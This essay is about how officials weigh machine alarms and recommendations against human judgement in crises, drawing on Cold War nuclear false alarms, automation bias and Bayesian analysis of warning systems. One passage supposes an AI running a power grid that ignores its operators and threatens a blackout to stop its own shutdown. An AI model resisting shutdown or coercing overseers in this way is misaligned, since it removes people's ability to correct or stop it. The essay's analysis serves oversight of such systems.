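# How a government decision-maker should weigh a machine's demands against human judgement in a crisis

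## What does it mean for a machine to make demands on a government?

Governments use machines to watch for attacks, to forecast what adversaries will do and, increasingly, to propose responses. In a crisis, a machine's output can force officials to make a decision within minutes or hours. A radar report, for example, may require an answer within five minutes. Calling such output a "demand" does not imply that the machine wants anything. How much weight the output deserves and who should make the final decision are old questions in nuclear command and weapons design, and the spread of artificial intelligence (AI) through military and intelligence staffs has reopened them.

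At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. One of three radars on the American west coast had indicated, with "high confidence", that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, a memorandum from the same day, Odom (1979) wrote that it was chilling to "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". No other radar confirmed the track, and no missile came.

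### Alarm, recommendation, ultimatum

Odom received an alarm, which is a machine's report that something is happening, such as a missile attack, that leaves little time to act. The official who receives an alarm must judge whether the sensor has detected a real object, and then whether that object is evidence of an attack. A few weeks before Odom's call, another American system had reported a track, also with high confidence, that came from a real object, but the object was falling out of orbit. Odom (1980) told Brzezinski in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the missiles detected in March 1980 were also real, and that the warning staff stood down after five minutes, once they had worked out that both would land in Kamchatka, on Soviet soil.

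A recommendation is a machine's proposal of what to do. It usually comes from a decision-support system, which is software that gives predictions or recommendations to a person who decides. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, an introduction to a set of articles on AI and the decision to go to war, point to reports that contractors have already tested such software for anticipating enemy attacks. They also describe a version of Meta's language model Llama that the company Scale AI promotes for planning military operations. Here the official must judge whether the proposal is wise, and the facts alone will not settle it. Advice to strike first might rest on a perfectly accurate reading of the enemy's preparations and still be terrible advice, since it also depends on what the government is trying to achieve and what risks it may impose on its citizens. (A forecast that an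 attack will come next month falls between the two kinds. The question is whether it is true, as with an alarm, but there is time to check.)

Engineers draw this distinction more finely. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) sorted the functions that a designer can automate into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. An alarm covers acquisition and analysis. A recommendation adds selection, and a weapon that fires by itself performs all four. Designers can set the degree of automation for each function separately, so a government can automate its radars heavily and still leave the choice of response entirely to people. This separation is easy to lose in practice. If a screen shows "missiles inbound" and "launch advised" together, an official who has satisfied himself that the first is correct may feel that he has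 also checked the second, though he has not yet examined it.

An ultimatum has three parts, according to George and Simons in *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy*, a study of how states use threats: a specific demand, a time limit for compliance and a threat of punishment for noncompliance. The official must judge whether the threat is credible, meaning that the threatener can carry it out and will do so if refused. He should also ask whether the threatener will hold off if he complies, because otherwise complying achieves nothing. Tim Sweijs, of The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), compiled 87 ultimatums issued between 1920 and 2020 and found compliance in almost half of them, according to the HCSS announcement of his book, *The Use and Utility of Ultimata in Coercive Diplomacy*. But the historical cases named in the announcement have governments on both sides, so it is unclear how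 far the figure applies to ultimatums from a machine.

How far this carries over to a machine depends on whose threat it is. A state may have a machine carry out the state's own threat. Once switched on, an automated launch system can fire weapons, or pass on the authority to fire them, without a new decision by the leadership. The best-known example is the Soviet Perimeter system, which could put launch orders in the hands of a few officers in a bunker. Perimeter served deterrence, which George and Simons define as using threats to dissuade an adversary from something it has not yet begun. It would become part of an ultimatum if the state added a demand and a deadline. Either way, people chose the threat, for reasons that another government can try to understand. That government can negotiate with them, and they can call the threat off unless they have deliberately given up the means to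 do so.

The other possibility is that an AI system makes the threat on its own. For example, software that runs a power grid might ignore its operators' commands and threaten a blackout unless they abandon a plan to shut it down. This presupposes a loss of control, meaning that the system acts outside the control of the people responsible for it and they cannot readily stop it. No foreign ministry can withdraw such a threat, and much of the evidence governments use to judge each other's threats, such as past conduct, alliances and domestic politics, would be thin or absent. One way to tell the two cases apart is to ask who could call the threat off. A criminal who has a chatbot write his ransom note has still issued a human ultimatum, because he can withdraw it.

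Erskine and Miller think that fears of AI escaping human control distract from the nearer danger that leaders will cede responsibility to software because it imitates human judgement so well. A government could face either danger or both, but they call for different reasoning. Officials who cede responsibility are treating advice wrongly, and they can correct that among themselves. A system outside anyone's control poses a problem of bargaining and force.

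### Final authority and effective control

Final authority is the legal right to make the decision that binds everyone else. Effective control is the practical ability to understand, question, change or stop what a machine proposes or does. The two often go together, but they do not have to.

Suppose a flood-forecasting system recommends evacuating a city, and only the minister may sign the order. She has ten minutes to decide. The screen shows one option, she cannot see the river gauges, and there is no hydrologist on the line. She has full final authority but almost no effective control. She can refuse to sign, but that would take no more judgement than signing, because she has no means of assessing the recommendation.

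In the United States only the president may order the use of nuclear weapons, but the alarm of October 1979 shows that this authority might have meant little that night. Odom noted that he could have put Brzezinski and the President on the line instantly, but with data too uncertain for anyone to make a confident decision. Procedure called for the duty officer at the command centre to convene a higher-level conference, which would have brought in Brzezinski, the Secretary of Defense and General Jones. He considered it, saw that no second radar had confirmed the track, and did not convene one. Although he had no right to decide anything about nuclear war, he determined whether the people who did would hear of the alarm.

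Erskine and Miller expect AI to widen this gap. Leaders may stay formally in charge while their role shrinks to endorsing outputs that they can neither understand nor audit. They add that the American intelligence community consists of 18 organisations, many of them rivals, and that each is likely to run its own systems, so a president may receive several conflicting machine assessments. They rightly count this as a further burden on the leader, but it can also be a safeguard. In October 1979 the alarm went no higher because one radar's readings did not match another's. Whether disagreement helps will depend on whether the systems are really independent and whether anyone has time to ask why they differ.

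### In, on and out of the loop

Governments usually answer such worries by promising to keep a human in the loop. The vocabulary comes largely from weapons policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the US Department of Defense classifies weapons by the operator's role. With a human in the loop, the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets itself while operators monitor it and can halt it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention.

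The terms also apply to government decisions in general. A human is in the loop if no action follows until a person approves it, so an official who cannot make up her mind prevents the action. If she is on the loop, her indecision permits it. In a crisis, when hesitation is likely and even reasonable, that difference may matter more than anything else about the arrangement.

All three phrases imply more human control than they guarantee. A "fire and forget" missile counts as having a human in the loop because a person chose the target, although nobody steers it afterwards. A commentary in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, suggests that it may be time to abandon the loop language for autonomous weapons because it falsely implies continuous human oversight. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* focuses on the human's behaviour,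 arguing that a person can be present at every step and still leave the thinking to the machine. A person in the loop therefore has final authority but may not have effective control.

### Errors of machines and errors of people

A warning system can raise a false alarm or miss a real attack. Designers can usually reduce one of these errors only by accepting more of the other, since a sensor that reacts to fainter signs will also react to more harmless ones. Odom mentions that calls at the lowest warning level reached the White House two or three times a year.

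People can err by accepting a machine's output without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, from errors of commission, in which a person follows a machine's wrong direction. In one of its examples, people at the British Post Office, who were not short of time, trusted a faulty accounting system despite substantial evidence that it was wrong, and 736 sub-postmasters were wrongfully prosecuted.

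Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's output even when it is more accurate than a person's. Not every refusal is algorithm aversion. The duty officer who waited for a second radar was checking the machine, as one would want him to.

Automation bias will often lead to war over a false alarm, and algorithm aversion to a missed attack. But automation bias can also lead an official to miss an attack. If he dismisses an agent's warning because he trusts a screen that shows no attack, he commits an error of omission. The effect of advice to "trust the machine less" on the risk of war therefore depends on what the machine is reporting.

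### Why a crisis is different

Most of what is known about people and automation comes from routine work, where tasks recur and mistakes come to light. A crisis lacks most of the conditions that make routine use of automation tolerable, including time. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), American satellites of the Cold War could give 25 to 30 minutes' warning of a missile attack, and radar gave three to seven minutes for missiles from submarines near the coast. The collection also quotes Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, who put the president's time to order retaliation at three to seven minutes. The pressure is worst under launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons after an attack is detected and before it lands. A state with a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can retaliate after absorbing an attack, has less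 reason to hurry. Kahn and colleagues note that time limits, workload and stress can make automation bias worse or reduce it, so a hurried official will not necessarily defer to the machine.

The events are also rare. No warning officer has ever handled a true report of a nuclear missile attack on his country, so such officers have experience only of alarms that proved false or harmless. Some of the available acts are irreversible. During the false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, American commanders sent up fighters or started bomber engines, which they could undo, but they could not have called back a ballistic missile.

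Lastly, nuclear warning offers little chance to learn from repetition. Tesla's driver-assistance software offered more. After a series of accidents, Kahn and colleagues report, the American road-safety regulator examined nearly a thousand crashes, Tesla recalled two million cars to add warnings and controls, and the regulator then opened a new investigation that covered the update. The process was slow and people died in the meantime, but there were enough cases to study and a chance to try again. With nuclear warning, people may learn very little even from a harmless failure. Two days after his telephone call, Odom (1979) reported in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that the cause was still undetermined, that there was no evidence of a malfunction, and that a falling space object now looked less probable. A caption in the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile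 Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* nevertheless attributes the alarm to a space object.

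## What did officials do when computers reported a nuclear attack?

Odom's telephone call was part of one of the lesser-known false alarms. Five others, between 1960 and 1995, dominate public discussion of machines and nuclear war. In each, a sensor or computer indicated that missiles were on their way, and the people responsible soon decided that no attack was happening. The American alarms of 1979 and 1980 are documented in memoranda from the days that followed. Most of what is known about the Soviet and Russian cases comes from interviews and public statements, which are harder to check.

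American officials assessed a warning of attack in up to three stages, as Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Four command posts received warning data: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, which ran the warning system; Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers; the Pentagon's command centre; and an alternate centre in Maryland. When the data looked suspicious, duty officers at these posts held a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and began the first steps to protect the forces. The last stage was a missile attack conference, which included the president and which the United States had never held when the senators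 reported in October 1980.

The system also relied on both satellites, which detected the heat of a rocket motor, and ground radars, which tracked the missile itself. Because these sensors detect different physical phenomena, something that causes a false satellite reading is unlikely to cause a false radar reading at the same time.

### The moon over Greenland, October 1960

In the early 1960s American officers had less evidence to compare. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a chain of large radars, could give about 15 minutes' warning, but the satellites that would provide a second kind of evidence did not fly until 1970. In October 1960 the system's radar at Thule, in Greenland, picked up echoes from the rising moon, which led to a report of a missile attack. Officers quickly understood that it was false, according to the National Security Archive, which draws on a once-secret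 1975 history of American warning systems. The Archive's summary does not indicate that the report reached President Eisenhower.

The radar had detected a real object, but the system misinterpreted the echo, so testing the receiver for faults would not have exposed the mistake.

### Exercise data at NORAD, 9 November 1979

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's centre inside Cheyenne Mountain showed a massive Soviet attack, with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight. The computers automatically sent the warning to command centres elsewhere in the United States, in Canada and in Britain. The attack was a test scenario. According to the National Security Archive, attack simulation software used to test NORAD's computers had crossed into the live warning display, and newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong tape were a distortion. NORAD's commander later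 admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure. NORAD had asked for a separate computer for such tests but did not get one because of a lack of funds.

The main contemporary account is *NORAD False Alarm*, a set of memoranda by Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979). Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, told President Carter that NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the attack was spurious and rightly began to alert others and verify it. The Pentagon's command centre called a threat assessment conference. Within a minute, officials there and at SAC had noticed that the warning conflicted with the satellites and radars, which were working normally and showed no launch. In less than six minutes, the officers in the conference had judged the threat false and saw no need for a missile attack conference.

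The response may not have gone so smoothly. In a headline to a set of declassified documents, the National Security Archive states that NORAD concluded an "attack was underway" eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 approaching missiles. If so, NORAD was treating the attack as real after the time when, according to Brown, the conference had dismissed it. Some weeks later, NORAD's officers gave Senator Hart another version, in which they had seen a "very high probability" of a false warning almost from the start. Brown and the officers both had reason to make the response look competent, so the six minutes is best treated as the Pentagon's own estimate.

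At least ten fighters took off, as did the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces also moved. Wright (2015) writes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews were sent to their planes. Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, mentions only a preliminary warning to the missile launch centres. Brown assured Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Brown's account is safer to rely on, because he was writing within two weeks of the event to a man who could have checked it. It may also be consistent with Forden's, since Brown may not have counted a preliminary warning as a raised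 alert.

Carter did not learn of the alarm while it lasted. Defence officials told reporters that it had not seemed urgent enough to notify top government or military officials, according to NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979). The press reports alarmed the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, who complained to Carter on 14 November that neither the president nor his defence secretary had been told. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom dismissed the complaint as the start of a propaganda campaign. Carter, however, largely agreed with Brezhnev, and wrote on Brown's report that the error "should have been reported to me immediately", according to a source note in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*. Brzezinski's deputy, David Aaron, called the report "an unbelievable fuzzy-ball" and said it was impossible to work out from it what had happened.

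### A failed chip, June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, the display at SAC's command post showed two missiles launched from submarines towards the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed many more. SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. Within about two minutes of the first reading, SAC's duty controller had ordered the bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. Then the display cleared, and the crews shut the engines down but stayed on board.

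After a short pause, SAC's screen showed an attack by intercontinental missiles, and later the Pentagon's showed missiles from submarines. The Pentagon's duty officer convened a missile display conference. By then all four command posts were sure the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow any sequence a real attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different attacks.

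The duty officer then convened a threat assessment conference, the more serious kind, to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference also sets off protective steps. The Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for takeoff and left the ground after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack. It stayed in the air for several hours, the National Security Archive reports. By NORAD's chronology, compiled that July, 32 minutes passed between the first false reading and the end of the conference. SAC stood its crews down a minute later.

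A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarm. NORAD continuously sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. The messages had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros in place of the number of missiles, and the chip randomly changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD had no display of what it was transmitting, so its officers could truthfully report that all was clear while their equipment was sending attack reports to the other command posts.

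NORAD kept its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and on the afternoon of 6 June they reported a false attack again. SAC again sent its crews to start their engines, three days after a known computer error had produced nearly the same picture. Odom told Brzezinski in a White House memorandum that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), that this time officers had kept the alarm from reaching a threat assessment conference.

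On the morning of 5 June, two days after the first incident, Carter read a fact sheet about it. Brzezinski (1980) forwarded the fact sheet to the Defense Department with two questions from the president. Brown later told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

### The night call to Brzezinski

Robert Gates tells the most famous story about these alarms in his memoirs, as he heard it from Brzezinski. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to say that some 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski told him to confirm the launch and check that SAC was getting its planes off the ground. Odom rang back to report a full-scale attack of 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He let his wife sleep, since he reckoned that everyone would be dead in half an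 hour. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call President Carter, Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

Gates blamed exercise tapes for the call that woke Brzezinski, which would place it in November 1979, the date the National Security Archive gave in 2012. Wright (2016), in *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*, dated the call to 3 June 1980. Kimball's *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) originally gave the November date, which remains in the Global Issues version, *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019). In March 2020, after the Archive had published new documents, Kimball changed the date to June but kept the old explanation, so he attributed the June call to a simulated attack from seven months earlier. UPI (2019) used the November date and put the alarm itself at 3 a.m.

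The time of day is strong evidence against November. Forden says that alarm began shortly before 9 a.m., and officials at the time also said it happened in the morning. If Forden means Colorado time, it was almost 11 a.m. in Washington, when Brzezinski was very unlikely to be in bed. The June alarm began at 2:26 a.m. The missile counts also fit June better. According to Brown's memorandum to Carter of 7 June 1980, SAC's display showed 200 submarine-launched missiles and then, six minutes after its first reading, 2,020 intercontinental missiles. These figures are close to the story's 250 and 2,200, while the figure for November is 1,400. Bomber crews were starting their engines in June, which would explain Brzezinski's question about SAC. Odom was also involved that night, since the National Security Archive quotes him as having "monitored the call last night – eerie".

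June 1980 is therefore the better date, but it is less certain that the call happened as Gates tells it. In his memorandum of 6 June, Odom reminded Brzezinski of the conference three days earlier but did not mention waking him. If the "eerie" remark was also addressed to Brzezinski, it sounds like news to someone who had slept through the night. Odom's four o'clock alarm of October 1979 may also have been mixed into the story. The cause Gates gives is certainly wrong for June, so at least one part of the recollection comes from a different alarm. Historians have good evidence of a night alarm in June, but only Brzezinski's later word that he nearly called the president.

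### Stanislav Petrov, 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight, Moscow time, on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the senior officer on duty at Serpukhov-15, a secret bunker where Soviet officers monitored early-warning satellite data for signs of a launch. The system, in service only since the previous year, indicated that the United States had launched several missiles. Forden explains that its satellites looked towards the edge of the Earth so that a rising missile would stand out against black space and reflections from clouds and snow would cause fewer false alarms. But that night the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up in a way that maximised the sunlight reflected from high clouds.

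Petrov's superiors had told him repeatedly that an American attack would be massive. The computer reported only five missiles, and he later said that people do not start a war with so few.

Accounts differ on what Petrov did next. Forden and Kimball both write that he refused to pass the alert to his superiors, which Kimball says defied standard military protocol. In another version, he telephoned them but said the alarm was false. Both versions go back to interviews Petrov gave years later, and there is no published Soviet memorandum comparable to Odom's that would decide between them. The difference matters for anyone who takes Petrov as a model, because an officer who withholds a warning makes a decision that belongs to his superiors. If he instead reports the warning along with his judgement that it is false, they still make the decision, and they have better information than the alarm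 alone.

It is also unclear what would have happened if Petrov had reported the alarm as genuine. According to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), "only a doubting overnight officer" prevented a retaliatory launch. That assumes everyone above Petrov would have believed a new system's report of a handful of missiles and fired. Forden suggests that the Soviet command may not have wanted to start a war on such data, though he thinks hundreds of reported launches might have led to one. The Soviet leaders were certainly nervous. An American report described by The World concluded that they believed the United States was seeking decisive superiority, possibly to strike first.

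### The Norwegian rocket, 25 January 1995

Early on 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. It was the largest of its kind yet flown, and it climbed to nearly 930 miles on a path away from Russia. Russian radar technicians thought it resembled an American Trident missile that would explode high in the atmosphere and blind their radars, possibly to begin a larger attack. The scientists had given notice of the launch, but this evidently did not prevent the alarm.

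This report did reach President Boris Yeltsin. He said the next day that he had, for the first time, activated his "nuclear football", the device that lets a Russian president consult his military advisers and follow the situation. Activating it opened a consultation, and Forden's account gives no sign that Yeltsin was about to order a launch. Russia's satellites still kept continuous watch on the American missile fields, and Forden argues that Yeltsin's display must have shown that no massive attack was coming. This evidence supports a milder conclusion than Forden's statement that Russia was "poised, for a few moments at least", to launch a full-scale attack.

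### What stopped the alarms

| Alarm | Evidence against it | Time | Highest official known to have heard in time to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1960 | The echoes came from the moon | "Quickly" | Unknown |
| 9 November 1979 | Satellites and radars showed no launches | Under six minutes, by Brown's account | Officers in the threat assessment conference |
| 3 June 1980 | No launches on the sensors; displays that made no sense and contradicted each other | Minutes to reach a judgement, about 33 to end the alert | Odom, and perhaps Brzezinski |
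| 26 September 1983 | Too few missiles for a real attack | Probably under ten minutes | Petrov, and perhaps his superiors |
| 25 January 1995 | A path away from Russia; no other launches | Probably under ten minutes | President Yeltsin |

Only one of the five alarms is known to have reached a head of government while it lasted, and the evidence for that is Yeltsin's own statement. As far as is known, lower-ranking people resolved the others first, as the duty officer did in October 1979. The American system was meant to work this way, and a president woken for every suspicious reading would be worse off. But this meant duty officers' skill and instructions mattered more than the leader's qualities.

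None of the checks in the table would have worked every time. Comparison with other sensors settled both American computer failures, because the errors arose after the sensors had collected their data. It would have helped less at Thule, where the radar itself had detected a real object and there was no warning satellite to contradict it. The pattern of the reported attack exposed the June failure, because the faulty chip's output did not resemble a Soviet attack. Checking the pattern did not help in November, because people had written that scenario to be realistic, and Wright describes it as impossible to mistake for anything but an all-out attack.

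Petrov's reasoning is the most admired but also the most fragile. He thought that nobody would start a war with only five missiles. In 1995, a single missile worried Russian technicians because they thought a real attack might begin with one fired to blind their radars. An officer who applied Petrov's rule that morning would have correctly concluded that there was no attack, but for a reason his colleagues considered unsafe.

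Political conditions also affected how officers responded. Wright notes that relations between Washington and Moscow were fairly calm in November 1979, which made officers sceptical from the start, but Soviet troops were in Afghanistan within two months. Wright also points out that the Soviet Union test-launched 50 to 60 missiles a year in the early 1980s. If one of these launches had coincided with a false alarm, the satellites would have detected a real missile just as officers were checking them to see whether the alarm was false.

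### Did human judgement save the day?

American officials drew a reassuring lesson from the false alarms. Brown praised a system design that "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes". Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked, since people had correctly evaluated the false data and prevented any irrevocable reaction. There is considerable truth in this, because people did look at the screens, ask whether the warnings could be right and conclude that they could not.

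But the people judging these warnings had other evidence to go on. In 1979 and 1980, officers at SAC and the Pentagon did not depend on NORAD's computers alone, because the designers had given them direct lines from some of the sensors. With only NORAD's display, officers with the same good sense would have been guessing. Forden credits early-warning satellites with a major role in avoiding nuclear war, because in three of his four incidents (he leaves out Thule) people held back after the satellites detected no launches.

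In the clearest failure of June 1980, SAC's controller followed his instructions to alert the bomber crews on any indication of an attack. The remedy was a new instruction to compare NORAD's data with the sensors first, under most conditions. Even a reversible step is risky if the other side can see it. When reporters asked whether Soviet duty officers might respond to an American alert with one of their own, a defence official could say only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as America's.

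Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose work the National Security Archive summarises, is more critical of the officials. He treats the alarms as symptoms of how the command system was built, and thinks that blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape let its managers avoid learning from them. The people who ran the system also supplied much of the evidence that it worked. Odom had a similar worry to Sagan's in June 1980, when he urged Brzezinski in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* to set up an outside commission, because the Joint Chiefs and SAC could not be left to review the problems alone.

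A deeper difficulty is that the known false alarms are almost bound to be ones that ended well, because one that led a government to fire would be remembered as a nuclear war. Five good outcomes are also too few to show that the risk was low. If each alarm had carried a one-in-ten chance of disaster, far more than any government would knowingly accept, the chance of getting through all five would still have been about 59 per cent.

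Secrecy further limits which cases are publicly known. On 21 June 1978 the Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference that ended after seven minutes, when NORAD found a computer mistake in one of its radar systems. Odom (1978) described it to Brzezinski that day in *Daily Report Item*, a memorandum the government released only in 2013. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) announced more records from those years. NORAD's spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that computers or communications equipment might transmit false information two or three times a year, but before June 1980 nobody kept a record of such incidents, so some failures left nothing to release.

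The famous cases also leave out ordinary successes. In 1979 American officers held 1,544 routine missile display conferences, about four a day, and another 78 to evaluate possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 evaluations. Only four alarms in those eighteen months led to a threat assessment conference. This is evidence that trained people can sort harmless signals from suspicious ones, though most of the signals were presumably easy to judge. But the routine may also have made them less alert. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, wrote in November 1979 that the "complacency" about handling false alerts disturbed him.

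The common lesson is weak mainly because every alarm on the list was false, so the list cannot show whether the same people would have recognised a real attack. An officer who ignored his screen and always announced "false alarm" would have been right every time from 1960 to 1995. Had the missiles of 1983 been real, Petrov's doubt would have used up some of the few minutes the Soviet leadership had.

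Senators Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers who had dealt so well with erroneous data in June 1980 could have handled a real attack that began with a burst of similar data. An enemy who knew that officers distrusted contradictory displays might try to produce them. The senators also doubted that anyone could write a checklist for every situation, and they left open how much an officer should rely on the checklist and how much on his own judgement.

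The danger of such a mistake depends on what a government loses by waiting. Odom wanted to reduce that loss rather than rely on better officers. He called for forces and a chain of command that could survive a very large attack, so that a president could choose when to respond and would not have to do it "in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD". He also warned that the command system of 1980 might not survive a Soviet strike aimed at it. If an officer had doubted a genuine warning while the system was that vulnerable, the president might have lost the chance to respond at all.

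## How much should an alarm change a decision-maker's mind?

The probability that an alarm signals a real attack depends on how often the warning system detects attacks, how often it raises false alarms, and how likely an attack was before the alarm went off. An official who knows that the system detects 99 per cent of attacks would therefore be seriously mistaken to conclude, from that figure alone, that the alarm is 99 per cent likely to be true.

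### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, combines these quantities. In words, the probability that an alarm is true equals the chance of a true alarm divided by the chance of any alarm, true or false. In symbols, where P(A | B) means the probability of A given B:

P(attack | alarm) = [P(alarm | attack) × P(attack)] / [P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) + P(alarm | no attack) × P(no attack)]

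P(attack) is the prior, meaning the probability of an attack before the alarm.

In an illustrative case, the chance of an attack on a quiet night is 1 in 100,000. The warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 in 500 nights without one. Over ten million such nights, there would be about 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them and raise about 20,000 false alarms. Only 99 of roughly 20,100 alarms, or about 0.5 per cent, would be true. An alarm should therefore raise the decision-maker's estimate of the chance of an attack almost 500 times, but the alarm is still almost certainly false.

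If the same alarm sounds in a crisis, when the chance of an attack that night is 1 in 100, the probability of an attack rises to about 83 per cent, because 10,000 such nights would bring 99 true alarms and about 20 false ones. The sensor is no more accurate than before, but the official already had much more reason to expect an attack.

A good sensor could have a false-alarm chance of 1 in 500. In 1969 Lawrence Lynn, a White House defence analyst, estimated that the new warning satellites might produce one false alarm a year, according to a collection of declassified documents from the National Security Archive (2019). He also reported that half of the initial reports from another system, over-the-horizon radar, were false. That share depends on how many real launches there were, so it cannot be used as the false-alarm chance in Bayes' rule.

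NORAD used a cruder rule with much the same effect. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading critic of quick-launch plans, described it in a passage quoted in the appendix to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013). NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence about the adversary's intentions, and positive indications from any two justified a high-confidence assessment. Intelligence thus worked somewhat like a prior. In a crisis it would already count as positive, so a positive indication from one sensor would be enough. Blair thought this dangerous, and the example supports his view because at 83 per cent, about one "high-confidence" warning in six would be false.

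### A second sensor

In the quiet-night example, the first sensor's alarm puts the probability of an attack at 0.5 per cent. A second sensor confirms 95 per cent of real attacks and wrongly confirms 1 per cent of the first sensor's false alarms. It would confirm about 94 of the 99 true alarms and 200 of the 20,000 false ones, which raises the probability to about 32 per cent. An attack is therefore still less likely than not, even when two good sensors agree. If the second sensor detects nothing, the probability falls to about 1 in 4,000.

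Suppose instead that the two sensors share a fault, perhaps because both send their data through the same computer, and the second wrongly confirms half of the false alarms. Then there are 94 true alarms and 10,000 false ones, and the probability of a real attack is still under 1 per cent. The official sees two sensors in agreement, as before, but their agreement is now very weak evidence, because a confirmation is less than twice as likely in a real attack as in a false alarm, compared with 95 times as likely when the sensors are independent.

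| Chance of attack before the alarm | After one alarm | After an independent sensor confirms it | After a sensor with a shared fault confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5% | 32% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 82% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 33% | 98% | 48% |
| 1 in 100 | 83% | 99.8% | 90% |

A government should therefore ask how often a second source would agree with the first if the first were wrong. In the 1970s analysts at McDonnell Douglas, a defence contractor, called the chance of simultaneous false alarms from two systems that measure entirely different phenomena "infinitesimal". This may be true of the sensors, but their data still have to pass through computers and communication lines. According to a summary by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2018), Ashton Carter, later Secretary of Defense, thought in 1987 that redundant sensors were very unlikely to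 mislead at the same time unless they shared a failure mode, in which case the system might defeat itself.

Software that merges all the evidence into one assessment could create such a shared fault. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Herbert Lin (2025), a Stanford specialist in technology and security, gives the exercise data of November 1979 as an example. He argues that an AI system integrating all the warning data would almost certainly have reported a real attack, because a realistic exercise supplies all the sensor readings that a real attack would. But the system could have found the contradiction that officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed only if it had its own direct lines to the satellites and radars, rather than just a feed from NORAD's computer.

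### How sure is sure enough?

A probability does not by itself tell an official what to do. She also needs to compare the cost of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability of an attack, W the loss from acting on a false alarm, and M the loss from waiting during a real attack. If she acts, her expected loss is (1 − p)W, because acting is a mistake only when there is no attack. If she waits, her expected loss is pM. Acting is better only if pM is greater than (1 − p)W, which rearranges to:

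p > W / (W + M)

M includes only what the government loses by waiting, such as missiles destroyed in their silos or the ability to give an order. It is easy to overestimate M by counting all the damage from the attack, most of which would happen whether or not the government fired first.

Launching nuclear missiles on a false alarm would start a nuclear war, so let W be 100. A country whose submarines could retaliate the next day loses comparatively little by waiting, so let M be 1. The threshold is then 100/101, or about 99 per cent, and only a crisis alarm with an independent confirmation passes it in the table. For a country that would lose its whole nuclear force by waiting, M might be 100. The threshold would then fall to 50 per cent, and a single alarm in a crisis would be enough.

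A second-strike capability lowers M, so it protects against false alarms even if the sensors don't improve. In *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, a reliability model of the American command system, Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985) compared four response policies, including launch only on impact, and noted that the choice depends partly on how reliable the warning is.

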